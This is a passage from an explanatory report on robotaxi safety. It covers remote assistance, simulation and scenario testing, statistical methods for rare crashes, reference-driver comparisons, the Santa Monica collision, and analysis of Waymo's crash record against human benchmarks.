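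The delays can grow quickly when many cars need help at once. Suppose 70 assistants serve 800 cars and each request takes 30 seconds. If each car normally asks for help once an hour, about seven assistants, a tenth of the staff, are busy at a time. If the traffic lights then go out and each car needs help after every three minutes of driving, the assistants can't keep up. They can handle at most 140 requests a minute, so about 310 cars will be waiting at any moment, with an average wait of more than two minutes.

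A power cut triggers all the requests at once, much as one cause can defeat redundant sensors that share a weakness. Hiring enough people for the worst hour would be expensive, so it would be better for the car to handle dark signals without confirmation, or to leave the road before it joins the queue. *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues, 2025) says that Waymo sets target rates for improper stops and for cars that need retrieval, and that these rates depend on the planned scale of deployment. For a power cut, a test in which the whole fleet meets dark traffic lights at once is more informative than an average rate.

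Wrong advice from remote assistants has already led cars to break traffic rules. In January 2024 a Waymo car went through a red light after an incorrect command from a remote operator, and a moped rider, apparently reacting to the car, fell. No injuries were reported. More recently, the NTSB found that a Waymo car had passed a school bus with its stop sign extended after relying on incorrect information from a remote assistant.

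### Do assistants drive?

The companies say their assistants give advice while the automated system does the driving. According to The Blaze, Waymo's safety chief described the assistant's answer at a Senate hearing as "just one additional input". Aurora cites a 2023 industry best practice that draws the same distinction. All seven companies told Markey that their systems would ignore dangerous advice.

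Koopman tests the distinction with an imaginary vehicle that steers itself along a track. A person on board who works its pedals is clearly driving. Koopman then moves that person to a remote office and replaces the pedals with "stop" and "go" buttons. Next, the software handles most traffic lights, leaving the person to respond only when it cannot reliably identify the colour. Finally, the company changes the job title to "remote assistant". Pressing "go" at a red light still sends the vehicle into the intersection, so Koopman argues that the person is still driving in any sense that matters for safety.

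The companies have a point about the physical task, because an assistant who confirms a green light does not control the car's speed or distance from other traffic, and the car can still brake for a cyclist. But the promised veto is weakest on the question the car sends to the assistant, since a car that could reliably tell the light was red would not have needed help. The assistant is in effect the driver for that decision, and the hazard analysis should treat a wrong answer as an unsafe control action. A developer could require a second assistant to confirm any answer that permits something normally illegal, such as passing a red light. The same applies to people who operate home robots remotely.

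How much legal responsibility assistants and their employers should bear is a separate question. Markey has asked the federal road safety regulator to investigate and, according to his office, is working on legislation to restrict the use of remote operators.

### Designing for how people behave

Passengers, owners and bystanders also affect safety, and they haven't been trained. Favarò and colleagues include "reasonably foreseeable misuse" among the causes that Waymo's hazard analysis has to identify, alongside malfunctions and functional insufficiencies. Misuse can be foreseeable even when the manual forbids it, because people may do it anyway.

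Uber's test car, for example, had a slot below the tablet that could hold a phone in clear view of the driver. (Investigators could not establish whether Vasquez had used it.) A designer who expected bored drivers to look at their phones would have removed the slot and made the car respond when the driver looked away from the road. Uber did anticipate one kind of misuse. Automated driving switched off immediately if the driver unfastened the seat belt. A robotaxi without a driver would need a different response to an unbuckled passenger, such as not setting off.

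Bystanders break rules too. The median of the road where Herzberg died had a decorative brick path across it, along with signs telling pedestrians not to cross. Uber's cars had covered that route about 50,000 times, and its drivers regularly met people crossing away from crosswalks. Uber trained its drivers for this with motorised dummies, but had not required its software to handle it. After the crash, the city replaced the bricks with rocks that are hard to walk on, and Uber added crossing mid-block to the goals its software could assign to a pedestrian.

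Other drivers are just as predictable. Of the 37 earlier crashes and incidents involving Uber's cars in automated mode, 25 were rear-end collisions in which another vehicle hit the test car. The drivers behind may well have been legally at fault, but a planner should still take the car behind into account when braking.

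## Testing in simulation and staged scenarios

A robotaxi that brakes hard for a pedestrian may get hit from behind. To find such problems without endangering people on the road, developers try dangerous situations in simulators and repeat a smaller number on closed tracks, with dummies in place of people. A simulated car can encounter more children running into the road in one night than a real car does in years. The results are useful only if the team picked the right situations and the simulator reproduces real road conditions.

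### From a sentence to a set of runs

Engineers describe a test at three levels of detail. A functional scenario is a sentence, such as "a pedestrian steps out from behind a parked van". A logical scenario expresses the sentence as parameters with ranges. A concrete scenario gives each parameter a single value so that a simulator can run it.

| Parameter | Range in the logical scenario | One concrete run |
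|---|---|---|
| Car's speed | 10–30 mph | 25 mph |
| Distance at which the pedestrian appears | 8–40 m | 20 m |
| Pedestrian's speed | 0.5–3 m/s | 1.4 m/s |
| Pedestrian's height | 0.9–2.0 m | 1.1 m |
| Hardest braking the road allows | 3–8 m/s² | 7 m/s² |

Five parameters with ten values each give 100,000 combinations for just one of hundreds of scenarios. A common shortcut is to choose runs so that every pair of values occurs together at least once, which takes fewer than 200 runs here. This would expose a failure that needs a short pedestrian and a wet road, but could easily miss one that also needs a high speed. Alternatively, a search program can use the result of each run to choose the next, moving towards the values at which the car only just stops.

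Coverage is the fraction of cases a team has tested from a list that people wrote, such as every pair of values in every scenario for every type of road in the operational design domain. A team could cover the whole table above without a single run in which the pedestrian is lying on the ground, as a pedestrian was when a Cruise robotaxi hit her in 2023. If the only pass criterion is avoiding a collision, a car that stopped at every parked van would pass this scenario, so the team also has to include runs in which nobody steps out and check that the car keeps going.

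### What makes a simulator believable

The simplest simulations give the planning software a ready-made list of objects. They can test whether the car brakes for a pedestrian on the list, but not whether it would have detected her. To test perception, the simulator has to generate camera images and lidar returns, and a network may react differently to generated images than to real ones. The simulator also has to model the car's physics accurately, including how quickly the brakes respond and how the tyres grip.

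Other road users are harder to simulate. Many developers replay recorded traffic, in which every other car repeats its recorded movements. If the new software brakes earlier than the old software did, the recorded car behind cannot react and drives into it. Simulated drivers that react solve this problem, but the test result then depends on how well they imitate people.

Developers can check a simulator by running the same tests in simulation and with a real vehicle. Fremont, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, simulated encounters between a self-driving car and a pedestrian, then staged a selection of them with a real car and a dummy at a California test track. On the track, 62.5 percent of the cases that were unsafe in simulation were also unsafe, and 93.3 percent of those that were safe in simulation were also safe. The simulator was therefore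 a good guide to which tests were worth staging. The remaining 6.7 percent are a greater concern, because the real car behaved unsafely in cases that had passed in simulation. The study covered one car and a small number of track tests, so its percentages are weak evidence about other simulators, but any developer with access to a track can repeat the comparison.

Comparing only outcomes can also make a simulator look more accurate than it is. If the simulated car stops because it detected the pedestrian early and the real car stops because it happened to be going slowly, both runs count as safe. It is more informative to compare when each car first detected the pedestrian, when it started braking and how its speed fell.

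### Sampling rare crashes more often

Suppose that one in 1,000 cut-ins (another car moving into the lane just ahead) is very close, and that a robotaxi crashes in 2 percent of close cut-ins and in none of the others. Its true crash rate is 2 in 100,000 cut-ins. A team that simulates 10,000 cut-ins in their natural proportions will probably see no crashes. It would need about 5 million runs to expect 100 crashes, which is roughly enough to estimate the rate to within 10 percent.

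Importance sampling gets the same precision from far fewer runs. The team deliberately generates dangerous situations more often than they occur, then gives each result a smaller weight to compensate. If $p(x)$ is the probability of situation $x$ in real traffic, $q(x)$ is its probability in the test, and $f(x)$ is 1 for a crash and 0 otherwise, the estimated crash rate from $n$ runs is

$$\hat{r} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} f(x_i)\,\frac{p(x_i)}{q(x_i)}$$

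In the example, the team could make half of its 10,000 cut-ins close ones. About 100 of those 5,000 would end in a crash. Close cut-ins are 0.001 of real traffic and 0.5 of the test, so each crash gets a weight of 0.001/0.5, or 0.002. The estimate is 100 × 0.002 / 10,000, or 2 in 100,000, which matches the true rate. Without the extra close cut-ins, the team would need about 5 million runs to see as many crashes, 500 times as many runs.

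Published speed-ups are much larger. *Accelerated Evaluation of Automated Vehicles Safety in Lane-Change Scenarios* (Zhao, Lam and colleagues, 2017) reports a factor of 2,000 to 20,000 for a simulated automated car, with cut-ins modelled on recorded driving in Michigan. *Dense Reinforcement Learning for Safety Validation of Autonomous Vehicles* (Feng, Sun and colleagues, 2023) reports a factor of 1,000 to 100,000 from training the surrounding cars to choose the moments at which a dangerous manoeuvre would be most informative. These factors depend heavily on how rare the crashes are. If close cut-ins were ten times rarer in the example, the speed-up would be 5,000 instead of 500, with no improvement in the method. Speed-up is therefore a poor way to rank methods unless they were tried on the same problem.

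The weights come from the traffic model, and the method cannot detect errors in that model. If the robotaxi moves to a city where close cut-ins make up 0.3 percent of the total, its real crash rate triples to 6 in 100,000. The simulation still gives 2 in 100,000 with a narrow margin of error, and extra runs narrow the margin further without correcting the estimate.

The team also has to be roughly right about where the danger is. Suppose one of the 5,000 ordinary cut-ins unexpectedly ends in a crash. Its weight is about 2, so it adds 20 in 100,000 to the estimate, ten times the previous total. If the team had left ordinary cut-ins out of the test because they seemed harmless, it would have missed this crash.

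### Provable probabilistic safety

He and colleagues want to turn this kind of estimate into a proof that the failure rate is below their chosen threshold, $\theta$, a goal they call provable probabilistic safety. Shuo Feng, who led the 2023 study, supervised their work. A low failure rate in simulation is not such a proof, because it comes from a limited sample of runs, with a model of the machine, in a model of the world. Their condition adds an allowance for each of these:

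$$\text{simulated failure rate} + E_{\text{sampling}} + E_{\text{system}} + E_{\text{environment}} < \theta$$

Suppose the threshold is 10 failures per million trips and the simulated rate is 2. If the three errors could be as large as 1, 4 and 5, the real rate could be as high as 12, so the proof fails. More simulation can reduce only the sampling error, which is already the smallest. The team would do better to test the car on a track or collect more data on how people drive.

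Under the proposal, the team uses statistics only for scenarios in which it can't prove mathematically that the system never fails, and it repeats the exercise with lower thresholds as the system improves. For people whose behaviour depends on the machine, such as a passenger trying to defeat its safety measures, He and colleagues suggest assuming a reasonable worst case instead of estimating a probability.

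Separating the errors is useful in itself, since a team that has to write down a number for the environment error can't ignore it. Whether anyone can calculate these numbers for a robotaxi is much less clear. He and colleagues suggest comparing simulated with real runs to bound the system error, and comparing the simulated with the true distribution of scenarios to bound the environment error. Both require real data, which is scarcest for the rare scenarios that cause most of the harm. They present the idea as a roadmap and acknowledge that calculating these errors is difficult. For now "provable" describes the goal. (The threshold is a separate problem. One that they cite for cars, a crash rate of 5 in 10 million "per population", is a level that half the respondents to a survey found acceptable.)

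### Estimating what nobody has seen yet

ISO 21448 sets aside an area for hazardous scenarios that nobody knows about, and a method from the 1940s and 50s gives a rough idea of how many situations remain unseen. The Good–Turing estimate uses the types of situation that a team has seen exactly once:

$$P(\text{next is new}) \approx \frac{\text{types seen exactly once}}{\text{total observations}}$$

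If a fleet has logged 10,000 unusual events and 40 types have occurred only once, the chance that the next event is of a new type is about 40/10,000, or 0.4 percent. That is the fraction of logged events that would each have been new to a team that had seen only the other 9,999, because their types appear nowhere else in the log.

Among 500 unusual events a day, the fleet should encounter about two new types. The estimate doesn't show whether they will be harmless or deadly. It also depends on how finely the team sorts events. Treating every costume as its own type, instead of grouping them all under "pedestrian in costume", creates many types that appear only once, which raises the estimate. A team could therefore lower its estimate by merging categories. The estimate is also reliable only if the events come from the conditions the fleet will face next, so a log from Phoenix in summer is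 of little use for predicting new events in Boston in January.

Waymo monitors a related quantity, the rate at which it discovers new scenarios with high potential for injury. Favarò and colleagues list this rate among the evidence the company reviews before a release. Tracking only severe scenarios addresses part of the severity problem, but people still have to decide what counts as new.

### Comparing the car with a model driver

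Some collisions are physically unavoidable, so a count of simulated crashes doesn't show whether the car drove well. Developers therefore compare the car with a simulated human driver in the same situation. Waymo's reference driver, NIEON ("non-impaired, eyes on conflict"), is never drunk, sleepy or distracted, and is always looking toward the danger. Few people manage that for a whole journey, so NIEON is a demanding standard in this respect.

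The hard part is deciding how quickly NIEON should react. People respond quickly to a car that swerves at them and slowly to one that gradually drifts over, so a fixed reaction time of, say, 1.5 seconds would be wrong for many situations. *Modeling Road User Response Timing in Naturalistic Traffic Conflicts* (Engström, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes the Waymo researchers' solution. A driver expects the other road user to carry on normally, and evidence against that expectation builds up until the driver responds. The longer the evidence takes to build up, the later the driver responds, and the researchers fitted this relationship to people's responses in recorded traffic conflicts. Once NIEON responds, it brakes or steers as a person would.

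Waymo then compares its software with the reference driver in groups of scenarios, each involving either other vehicles or vulnerable road users such as pedestrians and cyclists. For each scenario, Waymo rates the software as better, worse or equal, based on whether there is a collision and how likely it is to injure someone. Each group has its own minimum score, which Favarò and colleagues do not publish. Because the score applies to the whole group, many good results can offset a few bad ones, which may share a cause.

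*Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System* (Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, 2022) reports results for reconstructed fatal crashes from Arizona. Each simulated driver took the place of the person who had to respond to someone else's mistake.

| | Crashes avoided | Reduction in risk of serious injury |
|---|---|---|
| NIEON | 62.5% | 84% |
| Waymo's software | 75% | 93% |

Outperforming an attentive driver is a better result than outperforming an average one. But Waymo built both the automated driver and the simulated attentive driver, and it ran the simulations. With so few crashes, the difference between 62.5 and 75 percent is only a few cases.

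The design of these tests also limits what they can measure. According to Favarò and colleagues, another road user's action starts the conflict in every collision-avoidance scenario. The comparison therefore covers how well the car responds once a conflict has begun, and largely leaves out whether a better driver would have avoided the conflict altogether.

### The Santa Monica collision

At about 8:30 am on 23 January 2026, a Waymo car with nobody inside hit a nine-year-old girl near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), a preliminary account, draws on video from the school and the car. The car had just dropped off a passenger at the school and turned left into a street where five cars were queuing in the opposite lane. The girl got out of the fifth car and hurried across the road, passing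 in front of that car and behind a large SUV. The Waymo was travelling at 17 mph and braked, but its front right corner hit her, causing minor injuries. NHTSA's *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026), which opened a federal investigation, describes the SUV as double-parked and mentions other children and a crossing guard nearby.

Waymo presented the crash as evidence of its cars' safety. According to Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026), the car detected the girl as soon as she began to emerge and slowed from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before contact. The company said that, based on its "peer-reviewed model", a fully attentive human would have hit her at about 14 mph. Waymo doesn't name the model in the post, but the description fits NIEON.

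The claim is plausible, though limited. If both drivers brake at 7 m/s², the difference between 6 and 14 mph means the human starts braking about 0.3 seconds later, which is a fairly reasonable delay to assume. The difference in speed also matters a lot for the child, because a car at 6 mph has less than a fifth of the energy it has at 14 mph.

Koopman, in *Is a Robotaxi Crash Really "Unavoidable"?*, objects that the comparison starts too late. A NIEON-style model measures only the response once the child is visible, so a driver gets no credit for having already slowed down because it is drop-off time and children are climbing out of cars. He argues that a careful driver outside a school expects a child to appear from between stopped cars. In Axios' *Robot vs. human* (2026), he points out that young drivers have quicker reflexes than old ones but much worse safety records.

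Waymo's own figures support his point. Braking from 17 to 6 mph takes more distance than braking from 15 mph to a stop. If the car had been going 15 mph when the girl appeared, the same braking would have stopped it before it reached her. Even the human driver in Waymo's comparison, who reacts more slowly, would have just barely stopped in time from 12 mph. Driving a few miles per hour slower would therefore have helped at least as much as the faster reaction did. This is rough arithmetic that assumes steady braking and the same distance to the girl when she came into view.

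It is less clear that the car was driving carelessly. Koopman concedes that outsiders don't know whether it had adjusted its driving for the school, and its speed of 17 mph was well below the 25 mph limit at that spot. But the car had turned a corner shortly before, so it may have been going slowly only because it was still accelerating. The crash also happened only about 40 feet past the end of a 15 mph zone, which the car would have left roughly two seconds earlier.

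A fairer reference driver would choose its speed before any conflict appears. In *How Safe Is Really “Safe Enough” for Autonomous Vehicles?*, Koopman suggests comparing a robotaxi's defensive driving with that of a competent commercial driver. Such a driver is harder to model than reaction time, because how slowly to pass a school is partly a matter of judgement. Still, a developer could record how fast careful drivers pass a school at 8:30 on a school day and start the simulated human driver at that speed.

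NHTSA is investigating whether the car "exercised appropriate caution" near the school, including whether it kept to posted speed limits. In questions reproduced in Waymo's reply, the agency asks how the company's cars recognise school zones and groups of children. It also asks for video of the 30 seconds before contact, which would include the approach that Waymo left out of its comparison.

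## What miles driven can and cannot prove

Waymo and Koopman disagree about how a careful driver would have approached one school. A fleet's crash record on public roads partly avoids that argument, because anyone can compare it with the record of real drivers, careful and careless. But the worst crashes are so rare that a car twice as deadly as a human driver could easily go tens of millions of miles without killing anyone.

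### The rule of three

Suppose a fleet drives $n$ miles without a death. To find out how high its true death rate $r$ could still be, assume that deaths occur independently and at a constant rate. The chance of seeing none in $n$ miles is then $e^{-rn}$. The 95 percent upper bound is the rate at which such a clean record would occur only 5 percent of the time:

$$e^{-rn} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad r = \frac{\ln 20}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

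Statisticians call this the rule of three. US roads had about 1.26 deaths per 100 million vehicle miles in 2023, so a fleet would need to drive 3 / 0.0000000126, or about 238 million miles, without a death to show that its death rate is no higher. At the 2022 rate of 1.34, which *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) uses, the requirement falls to 224 million miles. A single death would raise the requirement at the 2023 rate to about 376 million miles.

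Showing that a fleet is better than human drivers can take far longer. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation calculated that a fleet with 20 percent fewer deaths per mile than human drivers would have to drive about 11 billion miles to have an 80 percent chance of demonstrating the improvement with 95 percent confidence. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take 500 years to drive that far. Over that distance, human drivers would cause about 120 deaths and the fleet about 96, and chance alone could easily move the fleet's count by ten or more.

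Bigger improvements are much easier to detect. By the same reasoning, a fleet with 80 percent fewer deaths would need roughly 600 million miles to show that it beats human drivers. Injuries are far more common than deaths, so comparing injury rates takes fewer miles.

### Failure rates too low to test

Aviation engineers faced this problem decades before robotaxis. Critical aircraft software is supposed to fail less than once in a billion hours, and Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues chose the same rate as their fatality target for cars. By the rule of three, showing this would take 3 billion hours without a failure, or about 340 years for 1,000 machines running continuously. In 1993, Ricky Butler and George Finelli and, separately, Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini argued that testing alone cannot establish failure rates this low.

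Bayesian methods reduce the mileage by counting evidence from before the test. A simple version treats the earlier evidence as if it were a driving record of $a$ crashes in $b$ miles. If the fleet then has $x$ crashes in $n$ new miles, the estimated rate is

$$\frac{a + x}{b + n}$$

Suppose we treat the evidence from simulation and driving elsewhere as equivalent to 2 serious crashes in 20 million miles, a rate of 0.10 per million. The fleet then drives 10 million miles in a new city without a serious crash, and the estimate falls to 2/30, or 0.067 per million. On their own, the 10 million new miles would only rule out rates above 0.3 per million. Most of the precision comes from the earlier evidence, so the estimate depends heavily on the judgement that this evidence applies to the new city.

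Littlewood and Strigini used Bayesian analysis to show that, when there is almost no earlier evidence, a system that has run for 1,000 hours without failing has only about an even chance of running for another 1,000 without failing.

### Waymo's record

Waymo publishes its crash rates on a web page called the Safety Impact hub. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million rider-only miles in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. The crash rates include crashes regardless of who was at fault.

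| Outcome | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or worse | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% lower |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% lower |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% lower |
| Airbag deployed in the Waymo itself | 0.05 | 1.06 | 95% lower |

The rate of 0.01 is rounded and comes from very few crashes. The benchmark predicts about 58 serious crashes, while Waymo's percentages imply three (two in San Francisco and one in Phoenix).

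Three crashes in 271.3 million miles give an exact 95 percent Poisson interval of 0.002 to 0.032 crashes per million miles. These limits correspond to expected counts of 0.62 and 8.77. A fleet would have three or more crashes only 2.5 percent of the time at the lower count, and three or fewer only 2.5 percent of the time at the higher one. Even the top of the interval is 85 percent below the benchmark. Waymo leaves a crash out of this category if it has not obtained the police report by publication, so the count could rise. If it doubled to six, the top of the interval would still be 77 percent below the benchmark.

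Results for individual cities are much less certain. Waymo reports a 100 percent reduction in serious crashes in Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta, since it had none in any of them. The rule of three separates the three cities:

| City | Miles (millions) | Upper bound on Waymo's rate | Benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles | 67.1 | 0.04 | 0.15 |
| Austin | 21.1 | 0.14 | 0.17 |
| Atlanta | 8.6 | 0.35 | 0.22 |

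The evidence is strong in Los Angeles but weaker in Atlanta, where a fleet no safer than human drivers would have had about a 15 percent chance of the same clean record.

The number of injury crashes also varies a lot by type:

| Type of injury crash | Expected from benchmark | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between vehicles at an intersection | 404 | 15 | 96% lower |
| Front-to-rear | 169 | 88 | 48% lower |
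| Pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% lower |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | 97% lower |
| Between vehicles side by side | 68 | 12 | 82% lower |
| Cyclist | 65 | 9 | 86% lower |
| Secondary (following an earlier crash) | 55 | 23 | 59% lower |
| Motorcycle | 43 | 8 | 82% lower |

Intersections account for nearly half of the total reduction. Front-to-rear crashes fell least, and they make up about half of the injury crashes Waymo still has. In most of them, another driver probably hit the Waymo. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) found that in the more severe rear-end crashes of driverless cars from all operators, the automated car was hit about eight times for every time it hit another vehicle. Abrupt braking by the automated cars could also produce that ratio, so it doesn't show whether they could drive in a way that gets them hit less often.

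### How Waymo builds the benchmark

The figures for human drivers start with police-reported crashes and estimates of miles driven in the counties where Waymo operates. Waymo counts only passenger vehicles and excludes freeways. It then makes three choices that affect the result.

First, it counts crashed vehicles rather than crashes. If two cars each drive 100 miles and then hit each other, there has been one crash in 200 miles, but each driver has crashed once in 100. A robotaxi that crashes once in 100 miles therefore has the same crash rate as each of them. In 2022 the United States had 1.9 police-reported crashes per million miles but 3.3 crashed vehicles, so comparing a robotaxi fleet with the first number makes the fleet look nearly twice as bad as it should.

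The second choice is how to account for crashes that nobody reports to the police. NHTSA estimates that 32 percent of injury crashes go unreported, so Waymo divides the police figure for injury crashes by 0.68. Without this correction, the benchmark of 3.77 would fall to about 2.56, and Waymo's reduction in injury crashes would be 74 percent instead of 82. The 32 percent is a national estimate and may be wrong for particular cities. Waymo doesn't correct the figures for serious injuries or airbag deployments, which probably makes human drivers look safer than they are.

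Finally, Waymo adjusts for where in each city its cars drive. Suppose human drivers crash 8 times per million miles downtown and 2 times in the suburbs, and do a fifth of their driving downtown. Their average is 3.2. If the robotaxis do three fifths of their driving downtown, the fair benchmark for them is 5.6. A fleet with a crash rate of 4 would be 25 percent worse than the city average but 29 percent better than people driving the same mix of streets.

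The available mileage data don't allow a similar adjustment for time of day. That may bias the comparison against Waymo, because crash rates are higher late at night and a service that carries people home from bars probably does more of its driving then.

### An independent check

Waymo employees chose these methods, and Quartz (2026) reports that critics want more independent evaluation. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by US insurers, has published an evaluation of its own. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, read the descriptions of 736 crashes that operators had reported to NHTSA and judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police about each. Driverless Waymo cars had 64 such crashes over about 50 million miles to the end of 2024. Their rate was 1.28 per million miles, 68 percent lower than the human rate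 of 4.06. In *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), the president of IIHS concludes that the cars are safer than human drivers "on a limited scale".

Waymo's rate was 76 percent lower in Phoenix and 71 percent lower in Los Angeles, but only 35 percent lower in San Francisco. In Austin it was 3 percent higher, though that figure is based on two crashes.

The benchmark also matters a great deal in San Francisco. Teoh and colleagues give human drivers a rate of 1.27 injury crashes per million miles there, whereas Waymo's benchmark is 6.71. The correction for unreported crashes explains only a small part of the gap. Most of the rest probably comes from geography, since their IIHS figure covers a region that includes Oakland and its surroundings, while Waymo's is weighted toward the dense streets its cars use. Waymo's approach seems fairer for a fleet that stayed mostly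 within the city. Still, its 90 percent reduction in San Francisco depends heavily on that geographic weighting, and the wider IIHS comparison gives 76 percent.

Even this check relies on Waymo for the mileage and on the operators for the crash descriptions. Jang had a language model read the same kind of descriptions, and it identified only seven of the 26 crashes in which the recorded contact points showed that the automated car was the striking vehicle. Human readers may do better, but they are working from the same text. The IIHS paper is also a preprint and has not yet passed peer review.

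### Objections and replies

Hughes (2026), in *IIHS Claims Waymos Are Safer Than Human Drivers If You Squint*, argues that Waymo's sample is too small for such conclusions. Human drivers cover trillions of miles a year, but the size of that total hardly affects the uncertainty of the comparison. For an earlier set of 34 Waymo airbag crashes in 71.1 million miles, the margin of error is almost the same whether the human benchmark covers 100 million miles or trillions, because nearly all of the uncertainty comes from the small number of Waymo crashes. The main source of uncertainty here is therefore the count of only three serious crashes, which the interval calculated above already takes into account.

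Waymo also decides which outcomes to display. Waymo (2025) explains in the hub's release notes that it removed police-reported crashes from the page because California's records miss many minor ones, though the figures can still be downloaded. It later stopped comparing crashes with any property damage after NHTSA changed the reporting rules. Both reasons are sound, but the crashes still displayed are the ones where Waymo does best. In its earlier study of 7.1 million miles, the reduction was 80 percent for injury crashes and 55 percent for police-reported ones. The IIHS figure of 68 percent fills some of this gap.

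The hub also leaves out crashes in which nothing touched the Waymo. For example, a crash would not count if a cyclist swerved around a badly stopped robotaxi and hit a parked car. Police data omit untouched vehicles too, so the comparison is even, but it misses this kind of harm on both sides.

Waymo's cars are newer than the average car, and newer cars have better brakes and crash protection. A study by the reinsurance company Swiss Re, done with Waymo, addresses this using insurance claims. Jang (2026), in *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift*, summarises the results for 25.3 million miles:

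| Type of liability claim | Waymo's claims | Compared with all human-driven cars | Compared with recent models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Property damage | 9 | 88% lower | 86% lower |
| Bodily injury | 2 | 92% lower | 90% lower |

The recent models date from 2018 to 2021, so vehicle age explains very little of the difference, at least for claims. Two injury claims is a small number, but human drivers would have had about 25 over the same distance, and chance is very unlikely to produce a gap that large. Liability claims also give some indication of who was responsible, which the hub's counts do not, but liability claims would leave out a crash that a robotaxi provoked without being legally to blame.

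Empty cars are a bigger problem for the injury figures. Nearly half of the Waymo crashes in the IIHS study involved an empty car, so fewer people could get hurt. Jang measured the effect for driverless cars from all operators. Someone was injured in 28 percent of their more severe crashes, compared with 66 percent of similar human crashes. When the driverless car had passengers, the share was 44 percent. Empty cars account for about 42 percent of the apparent difference in severity.

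Waymo replies that its airbags deploy whether or not anyone is aboard, and the reduction in airbag crashes is also 82 percent. That is a good answer for the crash rate, but another concern is that empty trips add traffic. Waymo says its service would have to increase total mileage by over 80 percent to cause a net increase in crashes, which understates its case. At 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, against 3.77 for human drivers, a robotaxi would have to drive more than five miles for every human mile it replaced to cause a net increase in injury crashes.

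Waymo's record also combines results from every software release since 2020, not just the one now on the road, so a dangerous fault introduced last month would barely affect the total. Waymo's defence is that recent miles dominate. The cars had driven 170.7 million miles by the end of 2025, so more than a third of the total comes from the first half of 2026. The reductions Waymo (2026) reported for the 220 million miles to March, 94 percent in serious crashes and 82 percent in both injury and airbag crashes, were also nearly the same as in June.

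About 50 million of the miles came between April and June 2026. If a single release drove that far without a serious crash, the upper bound on its serious-crash rate would be 0.06 per million miles, well below the benchmark of 0.21. Fifty million miles without a death would leave an upper bound of 6 deaths per 100 million miles, several times the human rate. A developer can therefore check a new release for serious injuries within months, but will probably replace the software long before learning much about deaths.

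None of these objections comes close to explaining away a difference of this size. The evidence that Waymo's cars have had far fewer injury crashes than the average human driver on the same kinds of streets is strong. (Whether beating the average is enough is a separate question, since that average includes drunk and distracted drivers.)

### Fatal crashes

Waymo doesn't publish a separate rate for fatal crashes and says it hasn't driven far enough for a statistically significant result. It includes deaths in the "serious injury or worse" category.

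Teoh and colleagues found no fatal crashes in Waymo's 50 million driverless miles to the end of 2024. Human drivers in the same areas were involved in 4,895 over 222 billion miles, or about 2.2 per 100 million. (This rate is higher than the national 1.26 partly because it counts every vehicle in a fatal crash.) At the local rate, 50 million miles would produce about one fatal crash, and a fleet no safer than human drivers would have a one in three chance of having none.

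At least two fatal crashes have involved driverless Waymo cars since then. In January 2025, a speeding car in San Francisco hit vehicles waiting at a light, including an empty Waymo. In September 2025, a motorcyclist in Tempe hit the back of a Waymo and was then struck by another car. Neither Waymo appears to have been driving dangerously, but the human figure also includes drivers who were not at fault.

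Human drivers would be expected to have about six fatal crashes over 271.3 million miles. A fleet no safer than human drivers would have two or fewer about 6 percent of the time. If the actual fleet's full count is two, the result is encouraging, but it is much weaker evidence than the injury record.

### Other operators

No other robotaxi company in the United States publishes enough data for a comparable calculation. They must all report crashes to NHTSA, but no national rule requires them to report mileage, and Hughes notes that Tesla and Zoox don't share theirs. Teoh and colleagues counted 53 reported incidents for Zoox between 2021 and 2024, ten of which might have merited a call to the police. Ten such crashes would be worse than the human average in their study if Zoox had driven 2 million miles, but much better if it had driven 20 million.

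Tesla publishes crash rates for customers' cars using its driver-assistance software. A person at the wheel is supposed to prevent crashes, so the rates measure the driver and the software together and can't show how safely the software would drive alone.

NHTSA's reporting order does not cover Chinese operators' driving in China. Baidu has said that its Apollo Go cars average about one airbag deployment per 10 million kilometres, or about 0.16 per million miles. The rate for airbags in Waymo's own cars is 0.05 per million miles. The comparison means little without details of the streets, the speeds and how Baidu counts, and outsiders have no set of individual crash reports to check.

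Jang studied what kinds of crashes automated cars have instead of how many, which doesn't require the missing mileage data. Across all operators, the cars had a much smaller share of single-vehicle crashes and of crashes while turning across another car's path. A company whose cars crashed very often could show the same pattern, so crash types can't replace mileage. Requiring every operator to report its miles by month and city, as Teoh and colleagues recommend, would be an easy way to find out which fleets are safe.

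### Moving to a new city or road

Teoh and colleagues caution that their results may not apply to places Waymo has yet to enter. Across the five cities on the hub, Waymo's injury rate ranges only from 0.52 per million miles in Austin to 0.86 in Los Angeles, while the human benchmark ranges from 1.95 in Phoenix to 6.71 in San Francisco. The percentage reduction therefore depends largely on how dangerous human driving is in each place. In a new city with a benchmark of 2, applying the overall reduction of 82 percent would give a Waymo rate of 0.36. If the cars instead crashed about as often as they do elsewhere, the rate would be 0.67, a reduction of only 66 percent.

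Both predictions assume that the new city presents similar hazards. None of the current five cities gets much snow, so the record contains almost no evidence about driving in it, however many miles it covers. The record also excludes freeways, because Waymo has driven too few miles on them for a comparison. A car at 65 mph needs nearly seven times the braking distance it needs at 25 mph, and stopping in its lane is a tolerable fallback on a quiet street but could be deadly on a freeway. Good results on city streets are therefore weak evidence of how the same car will handle a freeway construction zone.

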